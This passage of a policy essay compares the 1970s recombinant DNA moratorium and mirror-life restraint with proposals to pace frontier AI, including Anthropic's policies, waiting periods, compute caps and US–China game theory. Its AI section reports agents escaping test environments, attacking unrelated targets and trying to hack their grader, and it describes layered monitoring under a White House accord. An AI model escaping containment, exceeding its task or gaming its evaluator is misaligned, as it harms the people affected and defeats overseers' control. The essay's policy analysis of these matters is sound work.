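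The council also appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, a nun and a man who ran a heating-oil business. They spent months hearing scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the rules. The council put this into law in February.

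The residents, whose careers didn't depend on the outcome, reached much the same conclusion as the experts. Some scientists had feared that a panel of amateurs would ban whatever it didn't understand. The delay was about seven months. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, partly because companies knew what the city would require of them.

### Rowe and Martin's mice

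Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH designed an experiment to test whether the feared infection would occur. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters. If *E. coli* carrying polyoma DNA could pass on the infection at all, mice were the most likely to catch it.

They first needed to know how infectious the DNA was without the bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

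The team then put the complete polyoma genome into plasmids and into phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and gave these to mice by mouth and by injection. No mouse caught polyoma from live bacteria that carried the DNA in plasmids. A few preparations did infect mice when injected, mainly those with two copies of the viral genome joined end to end. These preparations were far less infectious than the virus itself, so putting the viral genes into *E. coli* had made them much safer.

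This was a good test because it could have had the opposite result. But it covered only one virus in one bacterial species, and critics pointed out that it left other fears untested, such as the fear that bacteria in a person's gut might make a hormone or a toxin without any virus.

The team had to wait for permission and facilities because the experiment joined animal virus DNA to plasmids, one of the two kinds of work the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. The guidelines required a weakened host and the highest level of physical containment, and the P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland was not ready until early 1978. The precautions thus delayed the best evidence about the danger by more than three years. A small exemption, with early funding for one secure laboratory, would probably have shortened the episode.

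### Evidence and commercial pressure

NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps, and by the time of each step both the evidence and the commercial stakes had grown.

| Step | Main changes | New evidence by then | Commercial interest by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Some experiments exempt, lower containment for most others | Specialists in infection had judged K-12 very unlikely to cause epidemics | Genentech, founded in 1976, had announced human insulin from bacteria |
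| January 1980 | Low containment for most work with K-12 | The polyoma results | Several new companies; drug firms wanted larger volumes |
| 1981–82 | Most work with K-12 exempt; experiments once prohibited could go to review | Several more years without a known illness | Genentech had sold shares to the public; insulin was close to approval |

The evidence for K-12's safety was strong. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether scientists could accidentally turn it into a dangerous germ. The strain had spent so long in laboratories that it no longer settled in the human gut, and causing disease requires many genes to work together. The letter reporting their conclusions to NIH was very reassuring, though some participants complained that it left out their remaining doubts, especially about plasmids spreading to hardier bacteria. Biologists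 also discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain long stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria usually can't make working proteins from them without help.

The polyoma cloning results appeared in March 1979, so they can't have been the main published basis for the first big relaxation, which NIH had announced the previous December. Company profits don't explain it very well either, since much of the pressure at that point came from university scientists, who complained that colleagues in Europe could do experiments they could not.

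Commerce probably had more influence on the ten-litre limit. The participants at Asilomar had thought it particularly important to get better information before anyone used the technique on a large scale. But companies needed larger volumes to sell anything, and from 1979 NIH allowed them to exceed the limit case by case, although nearly all the new evidence came from small experiments. In 1982, however, NIH's advisers rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, though many companies would have welcomed it.

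The evidence justified relaxing the rules for K-12, and commercial pressure probably made NIH quicker to extend the relaxation to factories. Officials could have made these two influences easier to tell apart by writing down in 1976 which results would lower which level of containment. They had committed to revising the rules but had not said which results would justify a change, so critics could always suspect that they had reached their conclusion before seeing the evidence.

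### Criticisms of the episode

Scientists judged the safety of their own work. Berg, Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter and used the technique themselves, and nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar was a researcher. NIH then wrote the rules for research that it funded and wanted to succeed. It added more members of the public to its advisory committee in 1978, after the rules had begun to loosen. Scientists had the most to gain from going ahead, but they were also the most exposed to an accident and the only ones who understood the details. The example of the Cambridge board suggests that outsiders could have taken part much earlier without doing much harm.

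The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement possible in four days. But Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat. According to defectors, its staff later made bacteria such as plague resistant to antibiotics, one of the two types of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to halt. The voluntary halt depended on scientists' worry about accidents, so it could not stop people who wanted the dangerous result.

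The most difficult criticism is that the halt may have achieved little. No one is known to have fallen ill because of recombinant DNA in a laboratory organism. If the danger was close to zero from the start, the halt delayed research without preventing any harm. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided that he and the other signers had made a mistake.

However, the signers could not have known this in 1974, and delaying two types of experiment by seven months was a small sacrifice for finding out more. The delay for animal viruses was several times longer and harder to justify. The episode is poor evidence that a halt would work against a real danger, because the scientists never had to keep holding back in the face of evidence of danger. It is much better evidence about how to design a halt. The scientists halted a narrow class of work, set a date to review it, specified the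 safeguards that would allow most of it to resume, and lowered the standards as results came in.

### Conditions that may not carry over

Recombinant DNA was an easy case in several ways. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of their leaders knew each other. Most of these laboratories depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce rules without a law. Containment was cheap, at least up to P3, and a weakened bacterium copied DNA nearly as well as a healthy one. Hardly any money was at stake until Genentech was founded, two years after the letter.

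These comparisons had become topical by the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. A conference held there in February 2025, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, discussed AI in biotechnology as well as biological weapons, which the first meeting had avoided. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), from the American radio programme Here & Now, compared AI leaders' calls for a slowdown with an earlier pause in scientific research.

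| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | A small group of university laboratories | A handful of companies, with others some months behind |
| Who pays | Mostly governments | Mostly investors and customers |
| Containment | Cabinets, and hosts that die outside the laboratory | Locked test environments, from which agents have escaped |
| Cost of a weakened version | Slower, more awkward experiments | Loss of the abilities that developers are trying to create |
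| Commercial stake | Almost none at first | Among the largest of any industry |

AI resembles recombinant DNA research fairly closely in having few leading developers, though competition between them is much fiercer. A government that does not fund the work would need another way to impose conditions, such as controlling the supply of chips. The biggest difference is probably biological containment. Curtiss removed abilities that the bacterium needed to survive but biologists did not need for their research. The AI equivalent would be a system that does excellent research but cannot act outside a test environment. Nobody has shown that the abilities needed for research can be separated from the others as cleanly in AI as they were in *E. coli*.

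One part of Asilomar's legacy has nonetheless spread widely. ORF Middle East credits the conference with influencing both the NIH framework and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. AI companies have adopted a similar idea in their safety frameworks, which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities.

### Mirror life: restraint before the organism exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life, which may still be decades away. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism, most likely a bacterium, with all of these reversed.

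A mirror bacterium could be very dangerous because other organisms recognise molecules partly by their shape. Ireland (2026) describes the main fears in *Danger in the mirror*. Immune systems might not detect it, most antibiotics might not work, and the phages and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It would struggle to digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat, but it could grow on nutrients that have no mirror form. If it escaped and spread, it could cause untreatable infections in people, animals and crops around the world.

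Asilomar's method would be risky for mirror life. In the 1970s scientists could do recombinant DNA research in small, contained steps and relax the rules when the early organisms proved harmless. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment and defence become impossible. They see few reliable warning signs before then, so they think rules that adapt as the technology develops would offer little protection. They want countries to prevent the creation of the first mirror organism.

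Holding back at this stage gives up unusually little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), mirror bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits, unlike nuclear explosives, which some people once hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who used to work towards making mirror bacteria, agree that nobody should make them. According to Think Global Health, no scientist is known to still have this goal. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build synthetic mirror cells.

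*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. That may not be enough time for an institution to form. If, for illustration, governments had a 5% chance each year of setting up effective controls, they would have a 40% chance of doing so within 10 years and a 79% chance within 30. Even with 30 years of warning, slow diplomacy could therefore leave about a one-in-five chance of having no controls in time.

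### Sceptics, and experiments that could settle the matter

Not everyone accepts the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that going from mirror molecules to a living organism would be an enormous leap. Another of Cara's experts did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to expect mirror life late, but it does not affect how dangerous mirror life would be. The 38 scientists had deliberately given their warning early.

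Unlike with polyoma, scientists can test much of this without doing the restricted work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, told Ireland that researchers should next check whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. They could do this by exposing animals or lab-grown tissues to mirror proteins, which can't reproduce. The centre's computer simulations already suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. It has also listed further experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell, so evidence can accumulate while the restraint stays in place.

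The release condition is less satisfactory. Participants at the 2025 anniversary conference signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". They did not say who must be convinced. Researchers can use mirror proteins to test how an immune system reacts to particular molecules, but not to learn how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in soil or the sea. The condition may therefore be impossible to meet without making the organism. Since mirror bacteria have so little to offer, a ban that turns out to be permanent would sacrifice much less here than in most other cases.

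### Where to stop

The practical dispute in 2026 is about the research that leads up to mirror life. Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, would make them much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put it into an organism.

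Scientists discussed this line at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant called for unambiguous milestones at which everybody would stop and evaluate the evidence, while another thought it premature to identify measures to reduce the risk. Ellington, who doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, so people can evidently disagree about the size of a danger and still agree on where to stop.

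In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues describe trying to plan such stops from inside the laboratory. The group of two synthetic biologists, a philosopher of science and two ethicists has met about every three months to discuss the biologists' current work and where it might lead. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, similarly argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

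So far the restraint is voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. No major scientific body had imposed one by February 2026, to Fady's disappointment. Research that could make mirror life possible continues. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, who note that laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Progress could eventually enable more people to create mirror life. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect it.

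The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group, including members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that is working out where governments could put guardrails. The group has not yet published its recommendations. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early to act. She would like them to say which signs would show that it is no longer too early, and who should watch for those signs.

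## Judging the case for holding back AI capability research

Most sequencing arguments about AI ask somebody else to wait. In 2023 Anthropic wrote one about its own research.

### What Anthropic promised to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI models into safety levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model belonged at the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed some ability to act on its own. Each level required safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft. If its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards were adequate.

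The policy had every part of a sequencing argument, but Anthropic both had to wait and judged whether it had waited long enough. Anthropic also had not yet written the safeguards for the fourth level, though it promised to do so before training any third-level model.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. On this argument, pausing alone would remove only Anthropic's share of the danger, and its rivals' share might grow. That may well be right, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic dropped this one before anyone could test it.

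### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone (Amodei 2026). Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had escaped in July. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

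Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when an open letter asked for one. He asked then, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do all these things, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. It would also give the public time to decide how to use the technology.

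This argument from option value holds that waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. That is plausible as a claim about alignment research in 2023. But a pause that year could also have given governments time to train auditors, write disclosure rules and pass laws, none of which required a model that could hack. The same reasoning could justify postponing a slowdown forever, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem only because he names a specific change, that the dangerous behaviour now occurs.

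His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

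Training would continue throughout. Companies would take "adequate time" to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Applying that condition requires knowing what counts as adequate.

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, objected to the person making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. His more practical objection concerned the first step, for which Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds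 that an AI company has broken a promise can report it but has no power to penalise the company.

### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could improve its alignment methods and its protection against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called this very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary (as reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

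Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule under which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for capability research.

For other companies, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a longer version of Anthropic's wait. No company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the period considerably. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment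 is all that remains of the 2023 promise, and outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to changing its mind.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the six-week pause held back Anthropic's work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could answer the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

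### Safety cases

A safety case is a reasoned argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A release condition should make a pause last as long as the danger does, and requiring a company to halt development whenever auditors found its safety case unconvincing would achieve this.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that this approach would not work yet. He writes for the AI Futures Project, whose estimates went into Gan's model. His most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under great pressure to let companies continue, and dangerous work would then go ahead with their approval.

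He also thinks safety cases come too late. Thieves can steal a company's methods before it has built or released anything dangerous. A plan to stop just before the danger fails if stopping takes longer than expected. Rivals will find it harder to believe a company that promises to stop later than one that has already slowed down. The company that promises to stop later may also avoid running tests on which its model might misbehave.

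Some of these objections apply only if safety cases are the sole restraint, since a law could also require good security. The lack of a science of risk assessment is a harder problem. In August, Westover's colleagues had described an enforced limit on risk as their best guess at the ideal system. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the example of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company exactly at that limit would create an 11% risk over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), so regulators would need to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The experts on bird flu experiments had decades of accident records, and their risk estimates still differed by a factor of millions.

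Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases. He expects disputes over these decisions, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### Waiting periods and computing caps

A waiting period requires no judgement about safety. It slows recursive self-improvement directly, because a company must keep using its older models for research until the wait ends. A wait of fixed length slows research more as research becomes faster. If a company produces a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait keeps each model out of research for half the time that it is the company's newest. If a generation takes only one month, the same wait keeps researchers three generations behind.

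The waiting period would still end after a set time, whether or not the model had passed any test. Officials would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and companies could try to release many improvements that are each too small to qualify. Westover would accept a six-month wait as a stopgap, and Lifland and colleagues suggested perhaps nine months.

A computing cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for other research, including safety. A 15% cap would cut the share for capability research by more than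 three quarters, and the company could use the freed computing power to serve customers or do safety research.

It is hard to decide which work counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around this problem. Companies would devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and at least 25% to safety work whose code and results they had to publish, with limited exceptions. Companies would be unlikely to disguise capability research as safety work, because their rivals could read it.

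The AI Futures Project has estimated how long most of these measures would delay dangerous AI. In the table, full automation of AI research means that an AI can do this research as well as the best humans. To show what the extra time might be worth, the last column uses an invented 20% chance each year that governments form an effective institution.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Chance that an institution forms in the extra time |
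|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.1–0.2% |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 0.9% |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 1.7% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 4% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 6–9% |
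| 15% computing cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | 20% |

One group produced all of these delay estimates with a model. Larsen and Dean call the year a rough estimate. The figures for the longer wait are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on the wait starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement. The figures for the shorter wait depend on that wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

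In the first row, six weeks shrink to two or three days because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop research. By January it will have better methods to use in the run, so it recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a lot to give up in a close race, because he was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, while Lifland was measuring how much later danger would arrive.

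### An international agreement first

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes for a year or two. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and that only an international agreement could provide them because the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

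This proposal reverses the usual order in arms control, in which countries agree first and then stop. Whether the pause would help the talks depends on what each country wants to do if the other holds back. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that people too readily assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but the paper gives only his own views.

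In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. To complete the calculation, suppose that survival is worth 1 to you in a world your country leads, 0.75 in a shared world, and 0.5 in a world your rival leads, and that extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average value to you.

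| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each player does best by doing whatever the other does. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Two countries in a stag hunt can both hold back AI capability research without an enforcer if each expects the other to do so. A country that announces that its rival is bound to cheat makes cheating more likely.

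The result depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. If your rival thinks rushing carries only a 10% risk, it expects a payoff of 0.9 from rushing while you hold back, and it will rush regardless. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and it suggests that early talks should be about evidence as much as limits, because seeing a dangerous model fail a test would give a Chinese official a reason to hold back that a treaty can't provide.

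He also describes what makes such an agreement hard to keep. Governments can track chips, but better algorithms are much harder to detect, and they make every hidden chip more dangerous. An agreement that also approves the next step is more complicated than one that only stops work, because countries may have to share their methods with the people who assess them. A body strong enough to enforce the agreement everywhere might itself hold too much power.

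A single company can also try to start the process. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a frontier company unilaterally stops its capability research, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Irving was responding to the writer Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses and thought companies would more easily agree to pause if others did. Irving replied that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. His version resembles the suspension of missile tests that the United States could have offered in 1969. It would work less well in AI because outsiders can't observe a company's training runs the way radar could detect missile tests. Verified disclosure of computing use would partly solve this problem.

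| Condition | What ends the wait | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A convincing argument that the model is safe | Auditors or a government agency | No reliable way to make or test the argument |
| Waiting period | A number of days | The calendar, once officials have classified the model | Ends whether or not anyone has learned anything |
| Computing cap | Nothing, unless the law says so | Auditors of the company's records | Companies can disguise capability research |
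| International agreement | Agreement, then whatever it requires | Governments | May never happen |

The first condition fits the danger best, and the second and third are the easiest to apply. A government could combine them by starting with a waiting period and a cap, then lifting both for a model once auditors can judge its safety case. Lifland and colleagues recommended something similar in August and thought the US government could require a crude first pause with almost no preparation.

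### Losing momentum

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. A country might restart with its rivals closer behind it, or with so much unused computing power that progress jumped. He sees more merit in pacing, which means adjusting the speed of progress, but complains that nobody knows what it would involve in practice. As a result, he writes, supporters promise benefits it might not bring and opponents attack things its supporters do not want.

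The LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) makes a more extreme argument. It argues that rapid AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which depends on market sentiment. In its view, a pause would frighten investors and probably lead to an "AI winter", after which AI would advance only as chips slowly improved. If superintelligence then never arrived, people would keep dying of everything it might have cured, which wolajacy considers worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

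An opponent of a pause might fear that unused computing power will build up and make progress jump afterward, or that investors will leave for good and AI will lose its momentum. Either is possible, but the opponent cannot give both full weight, because each makes the other less likely. A jump in progress would mean AI had kept its momentum, and nobody would build up the unused computing power if investors had left for good.

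Bostrom's figures show how likely a permanent stall would have to be. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone and that research during a pause would lower this to 20%. Superintelligence gives survivors 1,400 years of life, while a pause that never ends leaves people with 40. Leaving out deaths during the pause:

Build now: 50% × 1,400 = 700 years

Build after the pause: 80% × 1,400 = 1,120 years

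Pausing is better unless the chance of a permanent stall exceeds (1,120 − 700)/(1,120 − 40), or 39%. If the pause only lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, that threshold falls to about 11%. So the argument about momentum is serious for people who think the present risk is moderate, but weak for those who think it is high. Anyone who cares about later generations would accept a larger chance of a stall to avoid extinction.

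There is little evidence that a stall would be permanent. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and the field recovered both times, although it took years. A computing cap would also be less likely than a halt to frighten investors, because it would move chips from research to paying customers.

Others dismiss a slowdown because it would require too many people to cooperate. Katja Grace answered them in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She found it odd that people could think they might build a machine able to remake the world, yet consider coordination beyond them. She had no strong view on whether to slow any particular research, but her first guess was that people "probably" should, and she wanted them to think hard before rejecting every way of doing it. She listed technologies that people had restrained despite their apparent value, including human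 cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. None of these had as much money behind it as AI does now, so her examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for AI.

### Chinese developers

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Westover estimates the lead at several months. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed, an American pause longer than that lead would let them move ahead.

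The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and may steal American algorithms. If American companies slowed down, others would have less to copy. Westover concludes that the American lead is larger than it looks.

Suppose the lead is eight months, and Chinese developers would advance at half their present speed if they had nothing to copy. If American companies stopped and prevented copying, the lead would last 16 months. If they stopped but left their models open to copying, Chinese developers could still catch up in about eight months, and would slow down only when they had nothing left to copy. So the claim that China depends on American work supports a longer pause mainly if companies improve their security first or at the same time. Anthropic cited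 protection against theft as one reason for the November delay.

How much Chinese developers depend on American models is uncertain. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Chinese developers had begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, but gave no figures.

The United States can also slow China in other ways, especially by restricting chip sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that these controls and the existing lead leave room for reasonable precautions. Chip controls may make a pause safer for the United States but an agreement harder to reach, since China has less reason to trust a country that is trying to hold it back. The AI Futures Project goes further and supports sabotage if negotiations fail. Chinese officials who read such plans might reasonably doubt that the United States was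 negotiating sincerely.

### What governments had agreed

By early December 2026, no government had made the leading companies slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no legal requirements.

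Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside audits could become the basis of a real release condition. For now, a company that fails an audit has promised to fix the problem but not to stop work until it does.

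A week earlier at the United Nations, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted to require companies to obtain licences before both development and release, and to halt recursive self-improvement.

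Aguirre adds that in the same week, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Common tests would let several countries use the same release condition.

The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. This modest step is the only one of these measures that directly connects the two countries whose agreement matters most. The others show that many governments want some control over AI, but not that the American or Chinese government would accept a limit on its own companies.

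### Applying the ratio test

It is easier to judge how a halt to AI capability research would affect q, the yearly chance that a protective institution forms, than how it would affect d, the yearly danger.

Most of the institution can be built without stronger models. Companies can log their computing use, embed evaluators and observe waiting periods with the models they have, and diplomats can negotiate without any models. A science of safety cases is the main exception, because researchers may learn things from more capable systems that they cannot learn from present ones. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from present models, that exception is small for now.

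Capability research may also help the institution by frightening people. The accord and the UN declaration followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. If progress stopped and nothing alarming happened for a year, governments might lose interest. But the models already in use will probably go on causing incidents, and it would be perverse to build more dangerous ones to keep politicians worried.

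The danger is much more disputed. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from a few percent to well over half, and nobody knows how much Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. The size of the American lead is known only roughly, but well enough to rule out an American pause of many years without China. People reach different positions largely because they estimate these quantities differently.

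| Estimate | Position that follows |
|---|---|
| The danger is small for years to come | Go ahead, and prepare the means to slow down later |
| The danger is near, but a year or two of safety research would greatly reduce it | Slow down at home, within the American lead, as Amodei proposes |
| The danger is near, and safety research needs many years | Pause now and seek an international agreement, as Lifland proposes |
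| The danger is near, and Chinese developers neither depend on American work nor will agree to stop | Keep a lead, and use only part of it for safety |
| A pause would probably be permanent | Go ahead, unless the present risk is very high |

Amodei's measures pass the test on the second estimate because they slow capability research somewhat and give the institution more time. They also pass on the third estimate, but a few weeks or months make little difference when safety work takes years. A long American halt passes only if Chinese developers slow down too, and the evidence for that is still weak. Verified disclosure of computing use makes sense on all these estimates because it slows nobody down and would let each side see whether the other was waiting.

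## Judging the case for holding back AI safety research

Most people who want to slow capability research want more safety research, and Amodei's case for pacing depends on using the extra time for it. But a few writers argue that safety research speeds up the dangerous work, gives reliable AI to people who may misuse it, or can't solve the problems that will remain once AI systems do what their developers intend.

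### When safety research makes AI more capable

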